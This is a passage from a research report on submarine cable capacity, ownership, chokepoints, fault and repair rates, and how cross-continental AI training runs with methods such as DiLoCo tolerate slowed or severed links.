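No route could carry the 6 Pbps that a single link would have needed in this version of Epoch AI's design. TeleGeography puts all international bandwidth in use worldwide at just over 6.4 Pbps in 2024.

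### From telecom companies to hyperscalers

Telecom companies traditionally built cables as consortia, in which everyone who wanted to use a cable helped pay for it. In the late 1990s, according to TeleGeography, new companies built many private cables and sold the capacity. After that boom, nobody built a new cable across the North Atlantic between 2004 and 2014.

Most of the recent investment on that route has come from hyperscalers. In 2016, internet backbone providers still used most of the world's international bandwidth. By 2024, content and cloud companies used almost three-quarters of it, and at least 80% on the Atlantic, Pacific and intra-Asian routes. A few companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, account for most of that use.

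These are shares of use, and a company can use capacity without owning the cable. Brodsky explains that the largest users prefer to own because, once they need enough bandwidth on a route, investing in a cable gets them capacity at cost, while existing cables may not have a large enough block to sell. The MAREA cable combines ownership with use by another company. Microsoft and Facebook, now Meta, announced its completion in 2017, and Telxius is a partner. Amazon's cloud division has the use of one fibre pair under an agreement that the Pacific Telecommunications Council announced.

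IEEE ComSoc's *Subsea cable systems* reports that Google has taken part in about 33 cables. Google's Pacific Connect programme, a group of trans-Pacific cables that will cost well over $1 billion, was due to open its first systems in 2026. Meta has developed more than 20 cables with partners. One is Candle, whose other backers include SoftBank (2025) and telecom companies from Malaysia and Indonesia.

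Meta's largest plan is Project Waterworth, a group of cables that will circle the globe. It will be the longest project to use 24 fibre pairs, and parts of it will lie up to 7,000 metres deep to avoid anchors and fishing gear. If each pair carries as much as one of Candle's, each section could carry about 570 Tbps, more than twice what the 72-trillion-parameter model would need with perfect overlap.

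Meta says Candle and other Asian cables will bring its products and AI to billions of people, which means serving users, not necessarily training models across oceans. But Mauldin points out that hyperscalers now route cables between their big data centres, which are not always near large populations. Such a cable would also suit a training run, and its owner could use it for one without asking a telecom company for capacity.

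### What a developer without cables would lease

Hyperscalers sell or swap some of their fibre pairs, and Mauldin notes that they also sell half and quarter pairs. At MAREA's capacity per pair, a quarter pair carries about 6 Tbps. Buyers who need less can lease a wavelength, one of the many colours of light in each fibre, usually at 100 or 400 Gbps.

Wavelengths are cheap by the standards of AI companies. At the end of 2024, the typical price of a 100 Gbps wavelength between Johannesburg and London was $32,272 a month. TeleGeography gives this as 5.9 times the price between London and New York, which was therefore about $5,500. *TeleGeography Workshop* (Boudreau, Hjembo and Mauldin, 2025) puts Los Angeles to Tokyo at 2.8 times the London to New York price and Marseille to Singapore at 4.5 times, or about $15,000 and $25,000 a month. Buying in bulk saves little at this scale, because a 400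 Gbps undersea wavelength costs 3.9 times as much as one of 100 Gbps.

For a run between London and New York, the monthly cost would be:

- about $5,500 for 4 Gbps, which needs only a small part of one 100 Gbps wavelength
- about $88,000 for 1.6 Tbps, which needs 16 of them
- about $1.75 million for 32 Tbps, which needs 320.

Even the last option would cost only about $5 million over a three-month run, less than the price of two of the 72-chip Nvidia racks in Epoch AI's design, at $3 million each. These prices exclude installation and the connections at each end. They also don't cover a backup path, for which a developer would have to lease capacity on a second cable.

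Finding 320 wavelengths for sale could be harder than paying for them. Jim Fagan is the chief executive of EXA Infrastructure, which sells capacity on Atlantic cables. He said in January 2026 that a quarter to a third of the capacity on hyperscalers' cables used to come back to the market, but that their cable teams were now "getting told to keep it all". *Atlantic crossing* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Fagan expects a severe shortage of wholesale capacity on the Atlantic around late 2027.

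Fagan has a commercial interest in that forecast, since his company wants to build more cables. Google's Nigel Bayliff answered on the same panel that six fibre pairs on each of two new Pacific cables, Honomoana and Tabua, had gone to commercial buyers. The two accounts concern different oceans, so both could be right. Fagan's forecast also fits Brodsky's figure of about 50% utilisation, because much of the unused capacity may belong to companies that don't want to sell it.

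A shortage of cable capacity would make little difference to a developer that needs 4 Gbps, but one that needs tens of Tbps would probably have to negotiate with a hyperscaler. The best-known developers without their own cables already work closely with one. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger technology companies to build their data centres, and those companies could carry the training traffic on their own networks.

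### Cost and building time

An undersea cable costs much less than a large data centre. *Almanac Issue 49*, an industry directory, uses a rough estimate of $50,000 per kilometre when an owner hasn't published the price. At that rate, the Candle cable would cost about $400 million. Another issue, the *Submarine Cable Almanac*, used $25,000, so the true figure could easily be half or double. Epoch AI estimates that building a data centre costs about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment, excluding the chips. Candle would therefore cost about as much as building 33 megawatts of data centre, while a campus for a frontier training run may need a gigawatt.

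By the same rule of thumb, a kilometre of undersea cable costs about as much as a kilometre of the buried cable in Epoch AI's design but has about a tenth of the capacity. Getting 6 Pbps across the Atlantic would take 11 cables like Candle, which would cost about $3.6 billion at MAREA's length. That is nearly nine times the cost of Epoch AI's whole land network but only 1.5% of the $240 billion for the data centres and chips, so a company that could afford the rest of the project could also afford the cables.

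Building them would be much harder. Miller counts about 15 new cables worldwide in 2025 and nearly 40 due in 2026, a surge worth about $6 billion, compared with an average of just over $2 billion a year over the past nine years. TeleGeography's *Forecasting the Next 10 Years of Submarine Cable Investment and Kilometers* projects that the Atlantic will gain an average of just over one cable a year between 2026 and 2035. Eleven extra cables would amount to most of a decade's construction on that route.

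Four companies build nearly all the world's undersea cables: SubCom of the United States, ASN of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China. US pressure has largely confined HMN Tech to East Asia and Africa, so a developer linking sites in America and Europe can realistically choose only from the other three. Cable ships are also in short supply.

Nico Roehrich, who directs Meta's network investments in the Asia-Pacific region, said in January 2026 that the standard time to build a cable had risen from 18 months to 48, RCR Wireless reports. But in 2017, when builders finished the MAREA cable in under two years, eWeek's *Microsoft, Facebook Complete Marea Cross-Atlantic Cable to Spain* put the norm at roughly five years. The two figures may start from different points, such as the first design and the signing of a contract.

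Waiting for permits can add years to a cable project. TeleGeography expects some of the cables due between 2025 and 2027 to be one to three years late. SJC-2, an Asian cable, was due to open at the end of 2020 but entered service in July 2025, after long delays over Chinese permits for the South China Sea.

Large data centres can take as long as cables, because the wait for electricity can be four years or more, according to TeleGeography. A developer that orders a cable and a grid connection together might get both at about the same time. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power, in which case the cable could well arrive last.

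Land fibre is cheap, but it can also cause delays. Bayliff said arranging four or five routes through remote parts of Finland often takes longer than landing a cable on the Norwegian coast.

### What Google and Meta said about AI demand

Bayliff and Roehrich made these remarks at the Pacific Telecommunications Council's conference in Hawaii, on a panel about how AI is changing demand for cables. Bayliff said "more cables is definitely the answer". He counted 21 cables across the Atlantic, seven of which will be retired relatively soon. His count is probably higher than Burdette's 15 systems because five of hers have two separate crossings. The retirements will reduce the number of alternative paths more than the capacity, since a cable from around 2000 carries far less than a new one.

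He also argued that cables should follow data centres to places with plenty of power, such as Scandinavia, because companies spend much more on data centres than on cables. The Norwegian campus in the earlier example is that kind of site, although he was talking about AI traffic in general, not training.

Roehrich was less sure how much capacity Meta would need. Asked whether it would use everything on its new routes, he said it was hard to tell, and compared the extra capacity to insurance. Meta had six fibre pairs in use and had never imagined needing them all. It now builds the largest cables it can, because new ones take years to arrive and operators can no longer count on big upgrades later. In the past, a company that had underestimated demand could often get much more capacity from the same fibre by replacing the equipment on shore. But "we're way closer to Shannon than ever before,"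 he said, referring to the theoretical limit on how much data a fibre can carry.

Traffic data don't yet show a clear jump from AI. TeleGeography found that growth in international bandwidth demand slowed from 45% in 2020 to 29% in 2024. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (TeleGeography, 2026) reports that international internet bandwidth grew by about 23% in the year to 2026, the same as the year before. That growth rate is a weak test of AI's effect, though, because hyperscalers move much of their data between data centres on private networks. EXA carried four times as much Atlantic traffic in 2025 as in the previous three years combined, but it had also bought three more routes. Mauldin wrote in *Connecting the AI Revolution* (June 2026) that there was still no simple answer to how much long-distance bandwidth AI will need.

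## Where do cables bunch together, and how often do they fail?

A developer that leases backup capacity on a second cable gains little if one anchor, earthquake or war can break both. Much of the world's undersea capacity passes through a few narrow stretches of water, and cables with different owners often lie close together on the seabed.

### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the number of cables that reach a country. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) counts 10 for South Korea, 14 for Taiwan, 28 for Japan and 60 for Great Britain, as of 2023. The number depends on where the boundary lies. For Taiwan, the paper counts 14 international cables that connect the island, 17 that pass through the waters around it, and 20 systems in a simulated blockade that disables every cable in the Taiwan Strait or within 100 km of the coast.

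Counting cables also gives a small old cable the same weight as a large new one. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that 44 cables pass through the English Channel and the other approaches to Britain, and that together they carry 25% of global data traffic. The 15 largest carry 24.4 percentage points of that. The other 29 carry only about 2% of the corridor's traffic, so they could replace very little if the large ones failed.

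The greater problem is that cables can fail together when they share a path along the seabed, a beach, a landing station or a trench on land. In India, around 13 of the 18 cables come ashore on one six-kilometre stretch of beach in Mumbai, according to a retired admiral quoted in Business Standard's *An oceanic task*. If one event could damage that whole stretch, India has at most six independent landings. Five of the next seven systems will join the same cluster. In Brazil, about 90% of cables land in the city of Fortaleza.

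A better measure is the share of traffic that passes through one area. Nobody publishes the traffic on every cable, so Porcellacchia and colleagues reconstructed it for 2023. They estimated each cable's path along the seabed, took data on the bandwidth in use between each pair of countries, and had a model send the traffic by the fastest route. In the model, a busy cable is slower:

*delay = delay on an empty cable × [1 + 0.24 × (traffic ÷ capacity)²]*.

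A half-full cable therefore adds 6% to the delay and a full cable adds 24%, which pushes some traffic onto longer but emptier routes. The table gives the results for the main corridors. The shares overlap because some data, such as data travelling from Singapore to London, crosses several corridors.

| Corridor | Cables | Share of global traffic | Share on the 15 largest cables |
|---|---|---|---|
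| English Channel and approaches to Britain | 44 | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| US East Coast, New York to Virginia | 32 | 20.4% | 19.8% |
| Strait of Malacca and Singapore | 29 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Central Mediterranean, near Sicily | 32 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Suez, Mediterranean side | 13 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Waters around Taiwan | 17 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Red Sea | 17 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

These figures are estimates from a model that often predicts the wrong cable. The researchers compared its routes with traceroutes, which record the paths of real data packets. For pairs of places with at least five traceroutes, packets had used 54% of the cables the model predicted, compared with 14% of cables chosen at random from the right region. Totals for a whole corridor should be more reliable than those for single cables, because a packet that takes a neighbouring cable usually still passes through the same strait.

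Cutting cables that carry a high share of traffic doesn't always do much harm. In the model, removing any single cable costs the world economy almost nothing, because operators reroute traffic. Cutting every cable in one area of about 200 by 200 km does the most damage in the Strait of Malacca, in the Red Sea and Suez, and on the undersea plateau east of Newfoundland. The same cut does little damage in the Pacific or the East and South China Seas, where other cables are spread widely enough to take over.

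### The main chokepoints

**The Red Sea and Egypt.** Cables from Asia and East Africa enter the Red Sea through the narrow Bab-el-Mandeb strait and cross Egypt by land to reach the Mediterranean. Estimates of how much traffic they carry vary widely. In *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, Cochrane (2026) puts about 30% of global traffic on this route, while Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate 6.5% for the Red Sea. A European Union expert group puts the share at 90%, but only for traffic between Europe and Asia. The 6.5% is the most credible global figure because others can check its method, though the 90% is more relevant to anyone who needs a link between Europe and Asia.

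**The Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf.** The National's *Fears of Middle East internet cuts over Iranian threat to undersea cables* (2026) reports that the International Cable Protection Committee counts five active cable segments in the strait. An official of Iran's Revolutionary Guards has spoken of seven. The cables in the strait carry less than 1% of international bandwidth, according to TeleGeography, so their loss would mainly affect the Gulf states. The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) explains that permits have favoured routes through Omani waters, so all five cables lie close together on one seabed path. A war or a dragging anchor may therefore damage all five at once.

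**The Strait of Malacca and Singapore.** Of the 29 cables in this corridor, 21 pass through a single area around the Singapore Strait. Singapore plans to double its cable connections to more than 50 and to add landing sites to the two it has, according to Jacobs in *The cables powering the internet are under the ocean*. The new sites will probably protect Singapore better than the extra cables will, at least against damage near the shore.

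**The Luzon Strait and the South China Sea.** Many cables linking South-East Asia with Japan or America pass Taiwan, some through the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines. Porcellacchia and colleagues don't count the strait separately, but they did simulate a war in which the two sides damage 82 cable systems across the South China Sea. The losses reached countries in Africa and the Near East, although in the same model traffic can easily be routed around a cut in any one part of that sea.

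**The Atlantic and Pacific coasts.** Transatlantic cables spread out in the open ocean and converge near land. One area off New York has 18 cables carrying 10.4% of global traffic, and another around the Strait of Dover has eight carrying 7.6%. Not every transatlantic route goes through both clusters. MAREA, for example, lands in Spain and avoids the waters around Britain. Pacific cables also follow many parallel paths, which is one reason a cut in any one area there does little harm in the model.

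### How often cables fail

Cables suffer about 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (Maccioni, 2026) reports that this number stayed stable between 2014 and 2025 while the total length of cable grew considerably, so the number of faults per kilometre fell. Accidental human activity, chiefly fishing and ships' anchors, causes 70 to 80% of faults. Most of the rest come from natural events, such as earthquakes and undersea landslides, or from equipment failure.

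The worldwide figures give a rough idea of the risk to one link. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* puts the network at 607 systems and about 1.5 million km. Dividing the yearly faults by the number of systems gives one fault per system every three to four years. Dividing them by length gives one fault a year for every 7,500 to 10,000 km, or somewhat less than one a year for a cable as long as MAREA. The rate for an ocean crossing is probably nearer the lower estimate, because anchors and fishing gear damage cables in shallow water and most of an Atlantic cable lies far deeper. During a 100-day training run, the chance of a fault on one such cable would be somewhere between 1 in 15 and 1 in 5.

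Local conditions can change these odds greatly. Taiwan's Matsu Islands depend on two cables through a strait that averages only 70 metres deep. According to CircleID, the cables were cut 27 times between 2018 and 2022, by ships and other causes. That is 2.7 cuts per cable per year, about ten times the world average per system.

Users barely notice most faults. On 29 October 2026, the West Africa Cable System, which connects South Africa with Portugal and Britain, failed between the Republic of Congo and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Congo Telecom's equipment switched to backup links automatically, and the company reported no disruption for its customers, according to Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase*. The repair ship was due at the site on 11 November, 13 days after the fault.

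### Cuts in the Red Sea, the Baltic and near Taiwan

The Red Sea cuts of 2024 caused much more trouble because several cables failed together in a conflict zone. Houthi rebels in Yemen attacked the cargo ship Rubymar, which drifted and dragged its anchor across three cables, about a sixth of those in the corridor. Porcellacchia and colleagues cite an estimate that the cuts affected 25% of European and South Asian internet traffic, with disruption across East Africa as well. Full repairs took about six months, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, partly because rival authorities in Yemen disputed who could grant the permits.

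More cables broke in the Red Sea in 2025, probably by accident. The National reports that internet services became very slow in parts of the Middle East, India and Pakistan. Operators sent traffic along longer paths, which increased delays for cloud services (Jain, 2026, *Asia can't afford a 'cloudless' day*). Some Red Sea capacity was still missing in April 2026. The Maritime Executive, citing an analysis by the network-security company FastNetMon, reports that the cable SMW5 had unresolved electrical faults because repair ships couldn't safely reach it. Customers had moved to other cables, one of which, TGN-Gulf, was running at its maximum design capacity. A developer looking for a backup path at that time would have been competing for capacity with other customers whose cables had failed.

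CircleID counts 11 disruptions in the Baltic Sea since 2023, though that figure seems to include power cables and gas pipelines as well as data cables. A disruption can have little effect on data traffic, because the countries around the sea also have links over land. On 2 January 2026, operators detected damage to a cable between Lithuania and Latvia. According to SpaceWar's *Lithuania assessing damage to undersea telecom cable to Latvia*, repair work was under way within days, and Latvia's prime minister said the damage had not affected the country's users. Police first suspected a particular ship but found nothing linking it to the damage.

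Sabotage is usually hard to tell from an accident. The Hindustan Times reports that nobody has shared conclusive evidence of sabotage in the Baltic and Taiwanese cuts that worry defence ministers. However, in 2025 a court in Taiwan sentenced the captain of a Togo-flagged ship with a Chinese crew to three years in prison for deliberately cutting a cable. Proving that a government ordered a cut is harder, particularly when the ship sails under another country's flag.

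### The Gulf in 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates before it damaged any cable in the Strait of Hormuz. Cochrane wrote on 26 May that no cable in the strait had been damaged. Five months later, Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026), relaying Reuters, described Tehran's plans to attack the cables if strikes on Iran resumed, and then to prevent repairs.

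The war nevertheless stopped construction of new cables in the Gulf. In March, the French cable builder ASN invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company when events make the work impossible. ASN was laying the Gulf section of 2Africa, a cable system that Meta and its partners are building around Africa and on to India. Most of that section is on the seabed but not connected to the shore, though some landings lack only the last five kilometres. Thubron reports in *Meta's massive undersea cable project delayed in Persian Gulf* that the cable ship is docked in Saudi Arabia.

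Repairs in the Gulf may have stopped too. The maritime data company Windward claimed in May that ASN had paused all repair work in the region after Iran announced that it would charge fees for cables, but ASN had not confirmed this to The National. Insurance alone could keep repair ships away. War on the Rocks reports that within days of the outbreak of war, major insurers gave notice that they would cancel war cover for ships in the Gulf. Seafarers' unions and employers then agreed that crews could refuse to sail there. The Indian Express' *Iran war* notes that even after a war, companies may have to survey the seabed again for wrecks and debris before working there.

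### How a repair works

To locate a break, engineers on shore send pulses of light into the fibre and time the reflection. Light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre in each direction, so a reflection that returns after 10 milliseconds comes from 1,000 km away. A ship then sails to the spot, pulls up the cable with a hook or an underwater robot, cuts out the damaged part and joins in a spare length. The table gives typical times for each stage from the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), which ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, produced with the International Cable Protection Committee.

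| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Find the type and place of the fault | 1 to 3 days |
| Assign a ship, load spares, get permits | 3 to 5 days |
| Sail to the fault | 2 to 5 days, over 10 in remote regions |
| Recover the cable and remove the damage | A few hours to several days |
| Join in the new cable | 1 to 3 days |
| Lay it back and bury it | 1 to 2 days |
| Test it | Less than 1 day |

On these figures, work at the site should begin 6 to 13 days after a fault in most regions, and the whole repair should take no more than about three weeks. The actual average wait before work begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. The numbers of repairs and ships stayed stable over that period, so ITU mostly blames permits. Some countries require a local crew, charge customs duty on spare parts or apply cargo-ship rules that can force a foreign repair ship to apply for an exemption.

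Average repair delays make the typical case look worse than it is. Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene* mentions one delay of 947 days. In a year with 150 to 200 repairs, one such case adds five or six days to the average. Permits still make a large difference between countries. Britain authorises repair ships in advance, and work there begins after about 8 days on average.

Larger cables also take longer to mend. Technicians have to join every fibre separately, and a 24-pair cable has 48 of them, compared with 16 in MAREA. The ship must hold its position for at least 24 hours for each cable joint, which requires good weather.

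### Too few ships for a bad month

War on the Rocks counts about 22 ships equipped to repair cables. Porcellacchia and colleagues count about 70 that could do the work, of which about 20 specialise in it. The specialised ships alone can handle 150 to 200 faults a year, which is only seven to nine repairs per ship. The system breaks down when several cables fail together or when a fault occurs far from the nearest ship. In February 2023, five of Vietnam's international cables were damaged within a short time, and full restoration took nine months.

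About 40% of the active cable repair fleet serves Asia and the Pacific rim, and another 40% serves North America, Europe and the North Atlantic, according to TechCentral's *The lone ship guarding Africa's internet*. Africa has one permanently stationed ship, the 43-year-old Léon Thévenin in Cape Town, which needs more than 10 days to reach a fault off North Africa. Its owner has ordered new ships for delivery in 2028 and 2029. Older ships lose 15 to 20% of their working time each year to extra maintenance, but a new ship costs $100 million to $150 million, and laying new cables earns more than repairing old ones.

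A ship also needs the right spare parts. A volcanic eruption in 2022 cut off Tonga for five weeks, and full restoration took almost 18 months. Most of that time went into confirming the specifications of the replacement cable, making it and shipping it from France.

Governments have begun to prepare for several cuts at once. The European Union set aside €60 million in 2026 for repair equipment that crews can store in ports and install on suitable ships. The United States has had no repair ship of its own since the Navy retired the Zeus in 2025. It pays the operator of two private ships up to $10 million a year to make them available on request, but they can be far away on commercial jobs when called.

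### The Atlantic and the Gulf compared

A link between the United States and Europe has several advantages over one that ends in the Gulf. Estimates of the number of Atlantic cables range from 15 to 21. They reach Europe at points from Scandinavia to Spain, and the Atlantic is among the oceans best served by repair ships. A developer could lease one path from New York to Britain and another from Virginia to Spain, which would share few hazards. The main weakness is near the American coast. Cutting the 15 largest cables there would require a coordinated attack, but those cables carry about a fifth of the world's traffic, and the remaining ones could absorb little of it.

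A sea route from Abu Dhabi to Europe has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea and Egypt, so trouble in any one of them can break it. To illustrate the difference from the Atlantic, suppose each of two corridors has a 10% chance of closing in a given year, independently of the other. A route that needs both has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% chance of being blocked. A developer with a separate path through each loses the connection only if both close, which has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of happening.

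Land connections reduce the Gulf's exposure to the Strait of Hormuz. Ynet reports that Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait have land links to Saudi Arabia, and that Kuwait also has one to Iraq. The Emirates have a second coast, on the Gulf of Oman, where cables can land without passing through the strait. But the land links may be too small to carry the traffic of several failed cables, and most data bound for Europe would still have to reach the Mediterranean through the Red Sea or Egypt. Data for a training run shared with a US site would normally have to cross the Atlantic as well.

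### Routes around the chokepoints

Companies and governments are building cables that avoid the most dangerous waters. Porcellacchia and colleagues found the same pattern in data going back to 1850. Countries built more new cable in periods of military tension, especially if they were on bad terms with the leading naval power at the time. The table lists the main current projects.

| Route | What it avoids | Progress |
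|---|---|---|
| Oman to Australia | Strait of Malacca, South China Sea | Laid in 2022 |
| Echo and Bifrost, through Indonesian waters | South China Sea | In service since 2025 |
| Google's hub on Christmas Island, between Oman and Australia | Strait of Malacca, South China Sea | Announced in 2025 |
| Blue-Raman, Europe to India | Egypt | Under construction or in advanced planning |
| Project Waterworth | Red Sea, South China Sea | In development |
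| SeaMeWe-6's land crossing of Saudi Arabia | Bab-el-Mandeb | Uncertain since the Iran war |
| Polar Connect and Far North Fiber, through the Arctic | All the southern chokepoints | Planned |

The finished routes mostly help traffic between Asia, Australia and America. A Gulf site that can reach Oman by land could also use them to send data east to Australia and across the Pacific to the United States, avoiding the Red Sea. The path is more than 20,000 km long, which adds at least 100 milliseconds each way, but low-communication training can easily tolerate that.

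The Gulf lacks a second route to Europe. According to Antena 3's *Prin Strâmtoarea Ormuz și Marea Roșie nu trece doar petrol*, SeaMeWe-6, a cable between Asia and Europe, was meant to carry traffic over 1,000 km of land fibre across Saudi Arabia. That route would avoid the southern Red Sea, where the Rubymar's anchor damaged cables. However, the land crossing starts at Al Khobar on the Gulf coast, so the cable feeding it has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

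Other detours also trade one risk for another. Echo and Bifrost avoid waters where China insists on approving repairs, but Indonesia has its own changing rules, such as requirements to use local ships, and its president has talked about earning money from the sea lanes. Polar Connect's planned route from Sweden across the Arctic to Japan and North America runs close to Svalbard. In spring 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted a covert exercise off Norway in which Russian submersibles practised disabling the two cables that connect Svalbard to the mainland.

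## What happens to a training run when the link is cut or slowed?

A cable fault can slow or cut the link between the sites of a training run. For example, two equal sites on different continents might use data parallelism to train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples. Each step takes 10 seconds of computing and requires each site to send the other 16 terabits.

### A slower link

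If the sites can send data the whole time they are computing, each step takes as long as the slower of the two activities. The last two columns of the table show how many steps the sites would have to run between exchanges to get back to full speed.

| Bandwidth left | Length of a step | Slowdown | Interval needed at 16 bits | Interval needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (1.6 Tbps) | 10 s | none | 1 step | 1 step |
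| 50% (800 Gbps) | 20 s | 2 times | 2 steps | 1 step |
| 10% (160 Gbps) | 100 s | 10 times | 10 steps | 3 steps |
| 1% (16 Gbps) | 1,000 s | 100 times | 100 steps | 25 steps |

Ordinary data parallelism does worse because it can overlap only about 1 second of sending with computing. Each step would take about 19 seconds at 1.6 Tbps, 109 seconds at 160 Gbps and 1,009 seconds at 16 Gbps.

No developer would accept a hundredfold slowdown, because one site working alone can process the whole batch in 20 seconds. Once a step takes longer than that, the developer does better by dropping the other site. Two equal sites break even when their chips spend half their time computing. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to reach that 50% level for Llama 3 405B with 26-second steps. Data parallelism needed 126.5 Gbps, while exchanging every 100 steps needed 2 Gbps and every 300 steps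 needed 0.7 Gbps.

### What longer intervals cost

Synchronising less often removes the slowdown but can make the model worse. With two replicas and 30 steps between exchanges, the penalty was close to zero. Tests on small models show what happens at longer intervals:

- *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* used eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. Compared with 30 steps, the loss was 0.2% higher at 60 steps, 0.9% higher at 120 and 2% higher at 240.
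- *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) used two replicas. Compared with data parallelism, DiLoCo's perplexity was 3.6% higher at 128 steps and 6.6% higher at 512, which is about 1% and 1.8% in terms of loss. With four replicas, however, 128 steps gave a better result than data parallelism, so differences of this size may be partly noise.
- Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained a 150-million-parameter model with intervals of up to 2,000 steps. At 1,000 steps its perplexity was 2.9% higher than at 50, or about 1% in terms of loss.

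Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps between synchronizations and found that long intervals harm larger models less. For their 2.4-billion-parameter model, a 1% higher loss was equivalent to dividing the computing by roughly 1.3, while losing one of two equal sites halves it. Even an interval of a few hundred steps is therefore probably better than giving up the second site. At 1% of the original bandwidth, the developer could send 4-bit updates every 25 steps and stay in the range where two replicas lost almost nothing.

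Using a slow link all the time has another drawback, because each update arrives late. *LACCO* compared three ways of overlapping the exchange with computing, using two replicas and 30 steps. Their losses were 0.2%, 0.4% and 2.9% higher than plain DiLoCo's, so the choice of method matters as much as the interval.

The developer would also have to change methods in the middle of a run. Douillard and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, training a model conventionally for 24,000 steps and then with DiLoCo for another 64,000. Perplexity rose briefly after the change because they restarted the learning rate at a low value and raised it again, but the final result was about as good as with DiLoCo from the start.

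Software can make part of the adjustment automatically. *Cross-region Model Training with Communication-Computation Overlapping and Delay Compensation* (2025) describes a system that measures how long it takes to run a training step and to exchange one fragment, then calculates how many exchanges fit into a round. The system always sends every fragment at least once per round, so on a very slow link the developer would still have to lengthen the round.

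### No link at all

If the link fails completely, the developer can wait for the repair, continue at one site, or let both sites train separately and merge their models later.

Waiting for the link to return delays the run by the whole length of the outage. Continuing at one site shortens that delay. Both sites hold the same parameters after each data-parallel step, so the home site can continue from the last completed step. It can process the full batch in 20-second steps or half the batch in 10-second steps. Either way, it processes half as much data per day as the two sites did together.

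This option sets an upper limit on the damage. If *s* is the share of the run's computing power on the far side of the link,

*delay ≤ s × length of the outage + time to repeat lost work + time to switch*.

With half the chips abroad, a 20-day outage delays the run by about 10 days. If the link never comes back, the remaining work takes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as long, where *s* is the share of chips abroad. That is twice as long with half the chips abroad, but only 1.11 times as long with a tenth. Based on the earlier figures, the chance of a fault on one Atlantic cable during a 100-day run is between 1 in 15 and 1 in 5. If every fault takes 20 days to repair and half the chips are abroad, the expected delay is 0.7 to 2 days, even with no backup link.

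A training run has to repeat little work after the link is cut. With data parallelism, it loses only the unfinished step. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, the home site keeps its own progress but loses the other site's work since the last exchange, which is at most 17 minutes' worth.

Switching can also be quick. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that keeps each replica within one data centre and exchanges gradients between centres. When a chip fails, the software takes its replica out of the exchange and the others continue. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. The difference matters to Meta because a run of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, but either pause is negligible compared with a cable outage of several days. If a damaged link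 kept failing and coming back, the developer could leave the far site out until the link was stable.

Losing a replica also changes how much data the model learns from at each step. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect with 256 chips and found no significant harm to the final model. In a test with two learners in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated chip failures reduced useful work to 70%, but the average score on text benchmarks fell only from 55.1 to 54.4. Both tests involved frequent, short failures, so they don't show what happens when half of a large run is cut off for weeks.

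When the link returns, the far site needs the current state of the model. In Meta's system, a returning replica copies it from the healthy ones while they compute a step, then contributes a gradient of zero. Every replica applies the same update from the summed gradients, so the returning one has the same state as the others when the next step begins. The copy must finish within tens of seconds. The trillion-parameter model's state of 48 terabits would take 30 seconds to cross an ocean at 1.6 Tbps, but 50 minutes at 16 Gbps.

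Training separately keeps all the chips busy and amounts to one very long DiLoCo round, but the evidence covers only short outages. The longest round that Douillard and colleagues tested, 2,000 steps, would last 5.6 hours in this example, while a 20-day outage would last 172,800 steps. They consider a single merge at the end of training a poor choice. A developer could still try training separately and merging after the outage without putting the run at risk. The home site would continue as if it were alone, and after the repair the developer would compare the merged model with the home site's own and keep the better one. If the merge failed, the developer would have wasted the far site's electricity and chip time.

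### When the limit fails

The delay is limited only if the home site has a complete, recent copy of the model and enough chips to train it.

Memory is seldom a problem for a large campus. The trillion-parameter model's state takes up 6 terabytes, which would fit on 75 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need 5,400 of these chips. Gradients and activations take more memory, but a site with tens of thousands of chips has enough. A small site that could hold only part of the model would have to stop training if the link were cut.

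Pipeline parallelism is a more serious exception, because each site holds only some of the layers and neither can complete a step alone. The developer can prepare by regularly copying the far site's layers home. Half of the trillion-parameter model's state is 24 terabits, so sending a new copy every hour takes 6.7 Gbps. If the link failed just before a copy finished arriving, the home site would go back to the previous copy and repeat about two hours of work. It would also need enough memory for all the layers.

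Some data-parallel software splits the model as well as the data. Li and colleagues describe a form used for Meta's runs across buildings, in which each chip stores only a share of the parameters and fetches the rest as needed. If the shares are spread over two sites, cutting the link leaves each site with an incomplete model. A variant called hybrid sharding keeps a full set of parameters within each group of chips. A developer who places one group at each site avoids this problem and sends less data over the link.

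The only current copy of the weights may also be abroad. If a company rents a foreign data centre for a whole run, *s* is 1 and the formula gives a delay of up to the length of the outage. The chips there can keep training, but the company can't supervise them or fetch the result by cable. In reinforcement learning, a home site that only generates attempts has weights that are a few steps old. It lacks the training software's running averages, so it would have to rebuild them before training went smoothly.

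### Longer routes and crowded cables

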